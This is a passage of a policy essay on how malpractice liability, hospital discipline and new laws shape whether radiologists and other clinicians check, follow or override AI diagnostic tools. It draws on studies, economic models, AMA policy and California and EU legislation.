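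The evidence on staffing is mixed. Froomkin and colleagues cite a survey in which fear of AI put Canadian medical students off radiology, but also figures showing unusually strong interest in the specialty among American graduates. A more recent study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), tracked 117,063 scans at an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The average radiologist's monthly number of these scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the total rose by only 16%. That resembles the third step, although the study doesn't show that the AI caused it. Patients' death rates stayed about the same.

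Loss of skill was a prediction in 2019, but there is now some direct evidence for it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the drop may have had another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. It also didn't involve any penalty for overriding the AI. But if relying on AI does weaken doctors' skills, a penalty can make itself look more justified, because doctors who rarely disagree with the AI get worse at judging when to do so and their overrides become less accurate.

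Developers may need fewer labelled scans as AI improves, which would ease the fifth step. But somebody still has to test the tools. In Moscow, Geneva and Stockholm, experienced radiologists made the final decision on whether a scan showed a bleed. A hospital that let this expertise disappear would struggle to tell whether its AI was still working.

Froomkin and colleagues consider protecting doctors from liability for overriding an AI unless they were grossly negligent, but accept that more patients would then be harmed by wrong overrides. They lean towards making meaningful human review part of the standard of care, even though paying for both the doctor and the AI would be expensive.

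### When a penalty is fair

A penalty for overriding an AI is easiest to justify when the AI is clearly more accurate than the user on the kind of case involved and the user has no important information that the AI lacks. Somebody also has to be able to judge whether an override was reasonable, and the penalty should apply only to overrides that were not.

Regulatory approval does not show that an AI is accurate enough to justify penalising people who override it. All three tools in Stockholm had approval in both Europe and the United States. When a tool flagged a bleed that the first reader had not seen, the reader was right at most 70% of the time with the best tool, but up to 97% of the time with either of the others. A radiologist reading the same scans should therefore take a flag from the best tool much more seriously than a flag from the others. A doctor may still be right to override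 even the best tool for a patient unlike those in its training data.

Researchers can test whether the user has anything to add. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares radiologists with eight leading X-ray algorithms. The algorithms rivalled the radiologists overall, but an average can't show whether radiologists would help with particular patients. The paper offers a way to find groups of patients for whom human judgment is likely to improve on the algorithms' predictions. A hospital could let radiologists override the algorithm freely for those groups and expect stronger reasons for other patients. If the user has nothing to add in any group, the organisation should ask why it needs a person to approve the AI's decisions.

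Judging individual overrides is harder. In the lung-clot study, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Follow-up scans don't establish whether an override was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan in that time.

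Counting overrides would not identify careless radiologists. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, a rough sign of attention. Those who did this least and those who did it most both rejected 19% of positive results, while those in between rejected 9%. A penalty based on the number of overrides would treat radiologists who ignored the AI the same as those who examined its alerts most closely.

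Individual records are also often too short to tell good judgment from luck. A radiologist who reads about ten lung-clot scans a month reads roughly 125 a year. If the AI flagged one in five and the radiologist rejected 12% of the flags, that would be only three rejections a year. A bail judge who decides hundreds of cases would have a more useful record, at least for the defendants who were released.

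In Moscow's audit system, experts reviewed 80 randomly chosen scans for each AI tool every month, whether or not anything had gone wrong. At the rates in the study, a monthly sample would contain about seven rejected flags, but a missed bleed would appear only once every three or four months. Samples of this size are large enough to learn which flags radiologists are right to reject, but too small to rank the radiologists.

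Those samples would also show a hospital the good overrides, which a lawsuit never does. Of the 305 flags that Moscow's radiologists rejected, 12 turned out to be real bleeds. If the hospital punished every rejection that ended badly, even radiologists who looked carefully could be penalised, and their only sure protection would be to accept every flag. If it punished only those who dismissed a flag without a proper look, radiologists could protect themselves by looking properly.

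A fair penalty would depend on what the radiologist did and knew at the time. In Geneva, 35 of the 101 false flags occurred because the tool misclassified thickened membranes that divide parts of the brain as blood. A radiologist who reopened the scan, saw the thickening and explained why it did not look like a bleed should not face a penalty, even if a small bleed later turned up there. A radiologist who rejected or accepted the flag without reopening the scan has a much weaker defence.

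## Who should pay when the user and the AI get it wrong together?

Judging the radiologist fairly doesn't settle who should compensate the patient. If an AI wrongly flags a scan and the radiologist agrees, the patient could seek damages from the radiologist, the hospital that set the pace of work, or the developer. Most reformers want to shift some of the cost away from the radiologist, but a radiologist who pays less for following a wrong suggestion has less reason to look for the mistake.

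### The developer's accuracy and the doctor's effort

The economists Yves Oytana and Marie Obidzinski model this trade-off in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. The developer first decides how accurate to make the AI and what to charge for it. A user, such as a doctor, buys it, sees its prediction and decides how hard to think about the case. Nobody else can observe that effort, so a court can't penalize the doctor for making too little. If the decision causes harm, the doctor pays a fixed share α of the loss and the developer pays the rest.

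In this model, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the doctor tries to find out whether treatment would help that patient if they were ill. The doctor treats when the AI predicts illness, unless they have learned that treatment would be useless. The doctor's effort prevents harm indirectly, because some healthy patients whom the AI wrongly predicted to be ill avoid a harmful treatment that the doctor has ruled out for other reasons. The doctor never discovers that the AI is wrong and never overrides it by mistake, so the model covers only part of what a real check involves.

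The doctor keeps working until

marginal cost of effort = α × (1 − q̃) × (1 − v) × c.

Here q̃ is the AI's accuracy as the doctor perceives it, 1 − v is the chance that treatment would be useless, and c is the harm from treating a healthy patient. The doctor therefore tries harder when they bear more of the liability or expect more errors from the AI.

If the doctor judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make the doctor fully liable, because the doctor then takes all of the harm into account. The developer pays no damages, but it still has a reason to make the AI accurate, because a doctor who has to pay for the AI's errors won't pay much for an AI that makes many. In the model, the developer is a monopolist and can charge the most the doctor would pay, so preventing an error raises the price by as much as the error would have cost the doctor. Moving liability to the developer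 would reduce the doctor's effort without giving the developer a better incentive to make the AI accurate.

This result no longer holds if the doctor overestimates the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of cases but the doctor believes it errs in 5%. The doctor then makes too little effort even when fully liable. The developer also chooses a level of accuracy that is too high or too low, depending on how the doctor's belief responds to improvements in the AI.

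For example, the doctor might think that the AI makes half as many errors as it does. An improvement that prevents ten errors then seems to the doctor to prevent five, so the doctor will pay for only five and the developer invests too little. If the developer had to pay half the damages, the improvement would be worth 7.5 errors' damages to it, with 5 from the damages it avoids and 2.5 from the higher price the doctor will pay. Developer liability can therefore lead to a more accurate AI, but it might not, because a better AI also makes the doctor try less hard, and the developer would now pay for some of the resulting harm.

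The doctor's estimate of the AI's accuracy could also rise faster than its true accuracy. An upgrade from 85% to 88% might convince the doctor that the AI had gone from 88% to 95%. The doctor then overpays for improvements and the developer spends too much on them. Making the developer share the liability lowers accuracy towards the best level, beyond which further improvements would cost more than they were worth. The doctor then expects more errors but pays for a smaller share of them, so they try harder only if their share of the liability (α) multiplied by the error rate they expect (1 − q̃) rises. For example, if the doctor's share falls from 100% to 80%, the error rate they expect has to rise from 5% to more than 6.25%.

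In this model, developer liability can make users try harder only by making the AI less accurate. The formulas also imply that such liability can both bring accuracy closer to the best level and increase effort only when the doctor's belief rises faster than the truth. When the doctor always halves the error rate, either accuracy improves and effort falls, or accuracy drops further below the best level.

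If users already overestimate an AI's accuracy, their estimate can't keep rising faster than its actual accuracy as the AI approaches perfection, because the estimate is already closer to 100%. For very accurate tools, the main argument for developer liability is therefore that it could produce better AI, though users might check its suggestions less.

Oytana and Obidzinski also consider a negligence rule under which the developer is liable only if its AI is less accurate than a set minimum. In principle, this would keep the user's incentive to make an effort, because the user would pay for the whole loss whenever the developer had met the standard. But courts would need to know how much accuracy is worth its cost for each kind of tool, and a minimum can't stop a developer from spending too much on accuracy. It would be better to directly correct the user's overestimate of the AI, but a monopolist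 gains nothing from telling customers that its product is worse than they think.

The argument for full user liability assumes that the user buys the AI, and of its assumptions this one fits hospitals least well. A radiologist usually works with a tool that the hospital chose. If the radiologist pays for the AI's errors and the hospital does not, the hospital has little incentive to pay more for an accurate tool, so one of the two reasons for full user liability no longer applies.

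### A discount for agreeing with the AI

A developer is unlikely to pay for a mistake the doctor made by ignoring a correct suggestion. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) therefore assume in *Explainability matters* that liability is shared only if the doctor agreed with a wrong AI. They first consider an "Oracle", an AI that gives no reasons. A doctor who wrongly rejects its answer bears the whole loss, L, while one who wrongly accepts it has a payoff of X, between −L and zero, because they can argue that the AI's agreement shows they were careful or that a defective product misled them.

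If the AI is right with probability p, agreeing has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × X and disagreeing has one of −p × L. Agreeing is the better choice for the doctor when p is above

p' = X / (X − L).

A doctor who bears the full loss from a mistake, whether they agreed with the AI or overruled it, should agree if the AI is right more than half the time. If the doctor bears only half the loss after wrongly agreeing, the threshold falls to 33%. If they bear a fifth (X = −0.2L), it falls to about 17%.

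The 17% threshold matters little if p is the AI's overall accuracy, since nobody would buy a tool that is right so rarely. It matters more if p is the doctor's own estimate for a particular case. Suppose a radiologist thinks, after studying a scan, that there is a 20% chance the AI's flag is right. If both mistakes would do equal harm, the radiologist should reject the flag, but accepting it is safer for them personally. The discount therefore penalizes doctors for deviating from the AI. Wei and colleagues expect the discount to grow as AI becomes more accurate, since agreeing with a reliable tool is easier to defend. They call this strategic agreement a form of defensive medicine.

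The second case is an "AI Colleague", which explains its conclusions so that the doctor can review them as they would another doctor's. Because the explanation should have revealed any mistake, the doctor bears the full loss whether they wrongly agree or wrongly disagree with the AI. The doctor can either agree every time or assess each answer independently.

In this model, the doctor's diligence k and the quality of the explanation E both range from 0 to 1. A doctor who assesses the answers catches a share k × p × E of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects a share (1 − k) × (1 − pE) of its correct answers. Assessing is the better choice when k is above

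k' = (1 − pE) / ((1 − p)E + 1 − pE).

If the AI is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.5 when the explanation is complete (E = 1) and about 0.81 when it is half as good. Better explanations therefore give less diligent doctors a reason to assess the AI's answers.

This calculation leaves out the effort of assessing them. With a complete explanation, assessment reduces the doctor's expected loss by p(1 − p)(2k − 1)L. For a doctor with a diligence of 0.6, that is 4.2% of L when the AI is 70% accurate, but less than 1% when it is 95% accurate. A busy doctor could easily decide that such a small saving wasn't worth the time. The formula also implies that each error becomes easier to catch as the AI becomes more accurate, which is doubtful because the mistakes that remain in a very good AI may be the hardest to spot.

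### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Wei and colleagues assume, but do not test, that explanations help doctors spot errors. But Oytana and Obidzinski cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) to argue that explanations have done little to stop people from overestimating AI.

Two experiments described by Mayrhofer suggest why. In one, Yeomans and colleagues asked people about software that recommends jokes, and found that explaining in detail how it worked seemed to make them less reluctant to rely on it. This is useful if the recommendations are good, but an explanation that makes people more willing to accept all advice does not help them identify bad advice. In the other, Jussupow and colleagues studied doctors making diagnoses with AI advice. Doctors who checked only the AI's assessment, without reconsidering their own, often failed to find or even look for evidence against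 it. An explanation could encourage this by directing their attention to the AI's reasons.

A box drawn around the suspicious area of an image is a simple form of explanation. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein's group, radiologists who saw these boxes still recommended a needless follow-up for about 80% of the X-rays that the AI had wrongly flagged. Better explanations might do more, but this result gives little reason to assume that an explanation will expose a false alarm.

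If a court overestimates how much an explanation helped, it can increase the doctor's liability without giving the doctor a reason to check. Suppose a doctor has a diligence of 0.7 and uses an AI that is 70% accurate. With a complete explanation, the doctor's expected loss is 0.22L from assessing the AI's answers and 0.30L from agreeing every time, so the doctor assesses them. If the explanation is only half as helpful, the expected loss from assessing them rises to 0.36L, so the doctor agrees every time. If the court still holds the doctor fully responsible because an explanation was available, the doctor's expected loss is 0.30L, five times the 0.06L from agreeing every time with an unexplained AI and bearing a fifth of the loss.

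Wei and colleagues argue that once an AI is accurate enough for certification, a developer gains more from making it explainable than from making it more accurate, because explanations shift responsibility to the doctor. They would hold the developer liable if an explanation misrepresented how the AI reached its answer and a diligent doctor couldn't have noticed. Their rule doesn't cover an explanation that accurately describes the AI's reasoning but makes a wrong answer sound convincing.

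The second case also makes two changes at once, giving the doctor an explanation and removing the discount for wrongly agreeing with the AI. A court could remove that discount even if the AI gave no explanation, as long as the doctor had another way to check. Radiologists, for example, can look at the scan, which may be more informative than the AI's account of it.

### Why the two models point in different directions

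Oytana and Obidzinski see a possible benefit in making developers share liability, while Wei and colleagues warn that sharing it encourages doctors to agree with the AI. They differ partly because Oytana and Obidzinski's model lets the developer respond by changing the AI's accuracy, while Wei and colleagues hold accuracy fixed. Oytana and Obidzinski also include the effort of thinking about a case, which Wei and colleagues leave out.

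The more important difference is that the Oracle's developer shares the loss only when the doctor wrongly agrees with the Oracle, whereas in the first model the doctor's share is the same for every error. This discount for agreeing distorts the doctor's choice. If the doctor bore a fifth of the loss after wrongly agreeing or wrongly disagreeing, the threshold for agreeing would return to 50%.

If developers paid a fixed share of damages both when doctors followed wrong AI advice and when they overrode correct advice, they would be paying in cases where their AI was right, which would be hard to defend in court. Developer liability will therefore usually favour following the AI, because it reduces what doctors owe only when they follow wrong advice. The exceptions are when the developer pays the patient without reducing what the doctor owes, or when someone else takes over the same share of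 the doctor's liability for mistaken overrides.

### Making the hospital pay

A hospital is better placed to do this because it employs the radiologist and chose the tool. Mayrhofer examines when an organisation should be liable for decisions its staff make with AI. Patients often find it easier to identify the organisation than the employee, and the organisation usually has more money.

The hospital does not pay automatically in Mayrhofer's version of enterprise liability. She starts from German rules, which are less strict than France's and make an organisation liable only if it was itself at fault, for example by failing to instruct or supervise its staff. The law presumes this fault unless the organisation can show otherwise. The organisation must take precautions that are possible and reasonable, and Mayrhofer uses psychological research to work out which ones are possible.

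Jussupow and colleagues found that doctors made the right diagnosis in about 77% of cases without AI advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. They seemed more likely to ignore wrong advice if they had already made their own assessment. Liel and Zalmanson found that people followed wrong AI advice even on a very easy task, matching lines of equal length. People working alone were right about 98% of the time, but those given wrong advice followed it in 27% of cases. They followed it less often when a second AI gave the right answer, and seemed to do better when they believed the task was important for safety.

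Mayrhofer uses this research to derive precautions a hospital could take. It could have radiologists record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, give them a second AI's advice, train staff to question both their own judgment and the AI's, or tell them how well each usually performs. A large hospital might have to do more than a small clinic. Mayrhofer also argues that if the human and the AI judge cases in similar ways, encouraging people to use their own judgment prevents less harm, so the law should require less of such encouragement.

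Making the hospital liable would give it a reason to provide the time and training that a real check needs, but it would not protect users who follow the AI unless the law also reduced their own liability. If the hospital paid instead of the radiologist, both when the radiologist wrongly followed the AI and when the radiologist wrongly rejected it, the radiologist would no longer face the courts' penalty for deviating from the AI, but would also lose the financial reason to check. The hospital would have to use supervision to give its staff another reason.

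The legal basis for the hospital's liability also matters. If the hospital pays only when a court finds its radiologist careless, any bias the court has against overrides affects what the hospital pays. Suppose it loses half of the claims over errors made by following the AI and 73% of those over errors made by overriding it. In the earlier checking example, following the AI without a check would cost the hospital 5 per case and checking would cost 6.3, including the effort. The hospital would then have a reason to tell its radiologists to follow the AI without checking. If it had to pay for all the harm regardless of fault, the costs would be 10 and 8.5, and it would want them to check. Liability for poor organisation could also work if courts look at how the hospital arranges its checks and not just at who disagreed with the AI.

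### Humans who absorb the blame

Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that the law relies too heavily on the person using the AI. That person may be there to work with the system or catch its mistakes, but can also serve as legal protection for the company that built it. Tschider wants to move liability to the people "outside the loop" who design, train, test and govern the system.

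Some of her examples are lawsuits over crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment, and the company blamed drivers for failing to do so. Tesla had defeated most of these lawsuits by the time Tschider was writing. The software steered the car instead of giving advice, but a developer of advisory AI can use the same strategy. It can require users by contract to review every output, then blame them for any error they miss.

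Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person absorbs blame and protects the technology and its makers. Other critics call the person a "liability sink". Relieving a radiologist of this blame only when they followed the AI would reduce the total blame but create a penalty for deviating from its advice.

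Tschider's proposed statute avoids this by exempting individual users from liability for negligence, whatever they did with the AI's output. Users would remain liable for reckless or intentional conduct. Developers would have legal duties to make their AI safe, accurate and fair, and people harmed by a breach could sue them. An organisation that licensed an AI would have to assess its risks and would be responsible for those it accepted, or for all of them if it skipped the assessment.

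Tschider mainly has consumers such as drivers in mind. If lawmakers extended the exemption to radiologists, it would remove both the deviation penalty and most of the legal pressure to check. A radiologist who signed a thousand flagged scans without opening them might be reckless, but one who took a quick look at each probably would not be. Tschider can reply that human supervision is a poor substitute for safe design. That reply is persuasive where users can't tell good output from bad, but weaker where they can. In the Moscow study, radiologists were right in 95% of their disagreements with the AI.

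### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

Doctors' organisations, including Medical Protection, complain about liability for both kinds of mistake. Lawmakers could address one complaint without the other, and the effect on checking would depend on which they chose.

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, published a governance framework for AI that performs clinical tasks such as diagnosing and recommending care. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability to each party based on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA added a more detailed breakdown of responsibilities later that month.

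The October principle would not shield everyone who follows an AI. If a hospital allows 30 seconds per scan, the radiologist has little ability to prevent a mistake, and the hospital should be held responsible. But a radiologist who saw clear evidence against a flag and accepted it anyway had the knowledge and ability to prevent the harm. The principle would therefore still give people a reason to act on contrary evidence. It might also discourage them from looking for it, unless "ability" includes what they would have seen had they looked.

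The policy the AMA adopted on 9 November gives physicians more protection. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the group wants laws to protect physicians who reject an AI tool or its recommendation. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient. Manufacturers and vendors would bear the liability instead, and would have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital or insurer that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted.

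The AMA is thus asking for protection in both directions, but a legislature might grant only one. The table shows the user's average cost per case under each option, using the earlier example in which the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. It assumes complete protection and includes 2 units of effort for each check.

| Decisions the law protects | Follow without checking | Check and act on it | Reject without checking | Cheapest for the user |
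|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.5 | 90 | Check |
| Following the AI | 0 | 6.5 | 90 | Follow without checking |
| Rejecting the AI | 10 | 4 | 0 | Reject without checking |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 | Either answer, without checking |

If liability rules protected only doctors who follow the AI, doctors would check its suggestions less. Protecting only doctors who reject its suggestions would remove the penalty for overriding it, but a radiologist could then dismiss every flag without opening the scan. If the rules protected both groups, doctors would have no reason to check except conscience.

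A rule that shields doctors from liability when they use an advisory AI tool "as intended" could encourage checking if the tool's instructions tell them to form an independent judgment. A doctor who merely copies the tool's answer would not have used it as intended and might lose the protection. However, developers write the instructions and would have a reason to demand more checking than anyone could do, because every missed step would shift liability back to the doctor. A court might prevent this by asking whether a doctor could realistically follow the instructions in an ordinary working day.

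The rule about required products should also distinguish between having to use a tool and having to follow it. A hospital can require radiologists to open a tool and still leave them free to disagree with it. Excusing them because the tool was compulsory would weaken a check that they were able to make. This is less of a concern when an insurer's algorithm dictates the decision, because a doctor's check can then have little effect. KMA's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution put to the Kentucky Medical Association in August 2026, addresses such cases. It calls for laws that would make insurers and their software vendors share liability when they use AI to dictate medical necessity. It would also ban contracts that put all the blame on a doctor for following an insurer's mandatory algorithm.

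The AMA's position conflicts with the FSMB's 2024 guidance, which emphasises physicians' accountability. Law360 reported at the time that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, preferred "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by how much the guidance focused on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

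Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in systems whose workings they can't see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants American regulators to keep their current approach to evaluating AI devices that generate content, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions concern regulation more than lawsuits, but they matter for checking because, if nobody monitors how often a tool is wrong at a particular hospital, radiologists there have to guess how much checking the tool's suggestions need.

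The hospitals have a point about the design of the AI, which they can't inspect, but not about the conditions in which their staff use it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* describes a proposal with a similar split, in which developers would answer for design, data and performance claims, health systems for local testing, training and workflow, and clinicians for checking in proportion to the risk. The proposal asks clinicians to document their decisions both when they rely on an AI and when they override it, but later calls for a log with a brief reason only for overrides. That log would bring back some of the extra work that discourages people from disagreeing with the AI.

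### What changes in Europe

A new Product Liability Directive will make it clearer that patients in the European Union can seek compensation from developers of defective AI. The directive covers software and imposes strict liability. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

The patient still has to show a defect. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given factors such as how the manufacturer presents it and how people can be expected to use it. Wei and colleagues doubt that a diagnostic AI is necessarily defective when it misses a lesion, because it arguably performed badly without being unsafe. An AI that is right 95% of the time will be wrong about some patients even when it works as the developer promised. A developer could also argue that people should expect a doctor to review its output.

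Patients made little use of the old product liability rules. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, or about 32 a year. They expect patients who are unsure whom to blame to sue the doctor or hospital instead, because proving a defect in complex technology is hard and expensive.

The directive does not by itself shield a doctor who follows a defective AI, because the patient may have a negligence claim against the doctor as well as a product claim against the developer. It could still lead doctors to check less if they successfully argued that the AI's defect excused their own mistake. The discount in Wei and colleagues' Oracle would then exist in practice. If courts judge the doctor's care separately, a patient can have a better chance of compensation without reducing the doctor's reason to check the scan.

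The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove negligence. A court could have presumed that a defendant breached a duty of care if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it did not expect agreement.

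The withdrawal may have changed little for advisory AI. The proposal's introductory notes suggested that it would not cover harm from a human decision when an AI had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that people can trace such harm to a human act. Mayrhofer finds this unconvincing, because an injured patient's main difficulty is showing that the human act was careless. To do that, the patient needs to know how the AI worked, how the user treated its advice and how the organisation arranged the review.

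Mayrhofer notes that the presumption about causation would not have applied to a claim against the user, because the user's mistake comes after the AI's output. But it could have applied to a claim against the hospital for an earlier failure, such as not telling radiologists how often the tool was wrong. A future law that covered advisory AI in this way would help patients show that a hospital had made real checks difficult, without making it riskier for a radiologist to disagree with the AI. Becker's Hospital Review cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey in which fewer than one in ten countries in the organisation's European region had liability standards for AI errors in health care.

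## Which rules would reward a real check?

Radiologists control how carefully they read a scan, but not whether the AI is right. If courts and hospitals judged them on how carefully they read the scan instead of whether they agreed with the AI, careful radiologists could protect themselves without following every flag. Several rules could move the law in that direction. Some only remove the penalty for overriding the AI or make checking easier, while others give users a reason to check.

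### The same scrutiny after either decision

Under equal treatment, a court or hospital would examine a mistake made by following the AI as closely as the same mistake made by overriding it. A radiologist who missed a bleed would have to explain how they read the scan, whether or not the AI had flagged the bleed. A flag would still be a reason to look again, but dismissing it would not by itself show carelessness.

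Trial judges could adopt this approach in their jury instructions, hospitals in their error reviews, and medical boards in their guidance. The support for it comes from the models and the older experiments in which people who had to answer for their accuracy checked more. The juror experiments on AI did not test such an instruction, and jurors who think AI is nearly infallible might ignore one.

Legislators have mostly looked at one side of the problem. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools by mid-2026, none of which had passed. One would extend malpractice to "negligent or excessive reliance" on AI, which could offset a penalty for overriding it. In the earlier checking example, a user who faces double blame for mistaken overrides would start checking again if blame for mistakenly following the AI rose by almost 40%.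 But a legislature can't know how large the existing penalty is, so it could easily add too much or too little.

Hospitals could also comply with equal treatment by ignoring both kinds of mistake, which would leave users with no reason to check except conscience.

### Telling the court how often the AI is wrong

Evidence of an AI's error rate helps a radiologist who overrode an unreliable tool, as it did in one of the two juror experiments. It also hurts a radiologist who followed that tool without checking. Both effects shrink the deviation penalty. With a very accurate tool, the effects reverse, and a radiologist who overrode it may want the error rate kept from the jury.

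American judges can admit this evidence under existing law if it meets the ordinary rules. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, the figure must be relevant, and the judge can exclude it if the risk of misleading jurors substantially outweighs its value. An expert who presents it must show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. A developer's brochure is hearsay if a party offers it to prove the tool's accuracy, so the lawyer will usually need an expert who can rely on it or a published study. In England, the parties need the court's permission to call an expert, but a judge is less likely than a jury to misread the statistics.

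Each side will cite the error rate that suits it. The Geneva tool was wrong on about 7% of all scans and about 6% of scans without a bleed, yet roughly 27% of its flags were false. When a resident had seen no bleed, about 94% of the tool's flags were false. All four figures are correct, but the last comes closest to the decision a radiologist makes when dismissing a flag. A judge could require the expert to explain which figure matches the decision in dispute.

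The best figure for the AI's errors would come from the radiologist's own hospital and the same version of the tool. But many American states keep hospitals' peer-review records (colleagues' reviews of one another's work) out of malpractice trials to encourage candour. A hospital that measures the AI's errors as part of such a review may produce figures that nobody can use in court.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that a new California law, SB 503, will require developers to give hospitals documentation on how their clinical tools perform, starting in January 2027. But if radiologists never see that documentation, it can't have been their reason for dismissing a flag. A rule that judges the user's process should give more weight to an error rate the user knew at the time than to one their lawyer found later.

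### Protecting staff who override

Employers can penalize workers for overriding an AI even when no case reaches court, and California came close to banning this in health care. The final text of AB 2575, as GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces it, would have barred employers from retaliating against people who provide direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an AI's output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except for any procedure that told them never to override the AI.

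Assemblymember Liz Ortega, the bill's author, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that nurses were in a "double bind". She said managers expected nurses to follow the AI, and nurses could be blamed if it was wrong or face retaliation if they overrode it. The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill. Hospitals and doctors' groups opposed it, and the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argued that the bill would expose employers to liability for disciplining a clinician whose override had harmed a patient.

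The final text partly addressed that objection by letting the state's Labor Commissioner consider other reasons for the discipline, such as a failure to meet the standard of care. The legislature passed the bill on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to Holland & Knight, he found the "solely" test impractical and said that the commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

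Both of Newsom's points had merit. An employer can nearly always find a second reason for discipline, so the word "solely" would have left nurses with little protection. Somebody would often have to judge the nurse's care to decide whether that second reason was genuine. A panel of clinicians could do this by looking at what the nurse knew and did before overriding the AI.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Right to Override Act*, would make retaliation easier to prove. It would ban adverse action taken "because" a health professional overrode an AI. Adverse action includes dismissal, poor performance reviews and worse schedules. The bill's burden of proof comes from an aviation whistleblower law, under which the worker has to show only that the protected conduct contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.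 Fines could reach $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations.

The federal bill also covers health professionals who decide insurance claims, which could include some staff in situations like the one alleged at naviHealth. But it protects only overrides of AI suggestions, while the California bill also protected reliance on them. LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) shows that the federal bill has been pending in a Senate committee since October 2025.

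Other state bills take different approaches:

- An earlier California bill, in LegiScan's *CA AB858*, would have let hospital staff override technology, but only with the approval of the patient's physician.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) would keep AI decision support under the control of registered nurses and make breaches of its AI rules a ground for discipline. The bill went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026.
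- California's SB 947, which Newsom signed, applies to employers generally from July 2027. Software output alone will not justify discipline, so a hospital that used software to score staff on their overrides would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

No study has measured whether protecting workers from retaliation leads them to catch more of an AI's errors. Such protection also doesn't shield them from lawsuits, and a worker who overrides the AI out of habit could claim it as easily as one who examined the patient.

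### Making employers provide time and information

People also need enough time to check. The American teleradiology study found that clear scans took roughly nine minutes each to read. At that rate, a radiologist can read about 53 in eight hours. A hospital that assigns 100 in that time allows less than five minutes for each. A court could treat that decision as the hospital's own negligence, whatever the radiologist wrote in the report.

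In the checking example, making checks easier can encourage checking as much as a large increase in liability. If a hospital halves the effort of a check from 2 units to 1, a user who bears the same share of the harm for both kinds of mistake will check when that share is more than about 29%, down from 57%. But even an effortless check isn't worthwhile for a user who faces a large penalty for deviating from the AI's suggestion.

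California has enacted a mild version of this duty. From January 2027, hospitals and clinics must take "reasonable steps" so that clinicians retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI informs care (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). The law does not require anyone to use that ability, and it sets no minimum reading time or maximum caseload.

Hospitals had objected to an earlier draft that made them "ensure" independent judgment. The California Hospital Association called that duty "structurally unenforceable", partly because it fell on the hospital and not on the clinician. A hospital can't make a radiologist exercise independent judgment, but it decides how many scans they must read. The final wording is closer to what a hospital controls, although a court or regulator would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable caseload.

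Users also need to know how often the tool is wrong. The April version of AB 2575 would have given staff written notice about any employer's AI they used, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows that by June, staff would have had to ask for the information, which included a summary of the tool's performance. The version that reached the governor contained neither right. California hospitals will receive performance data under SB 503, but that bill does not require them to show it to the people reading the scans.

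AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and deployers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends their own responsibility. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. Hospitals would have had a stronger reason to make checks work, because they could not have escaped all liability by blaming the clinician who missed the error.

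Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that regulators should design rules for the human and the machine as one system, and they cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. They also want regulators to specify the human's role, which could include correcting errors, justifying a decision to the person affected, or slowing the process down. A caseload workable for one role may be impossible for another. If the radiologist is there to catch the AI's errors, the hospital should base the caseload on how long that takes.

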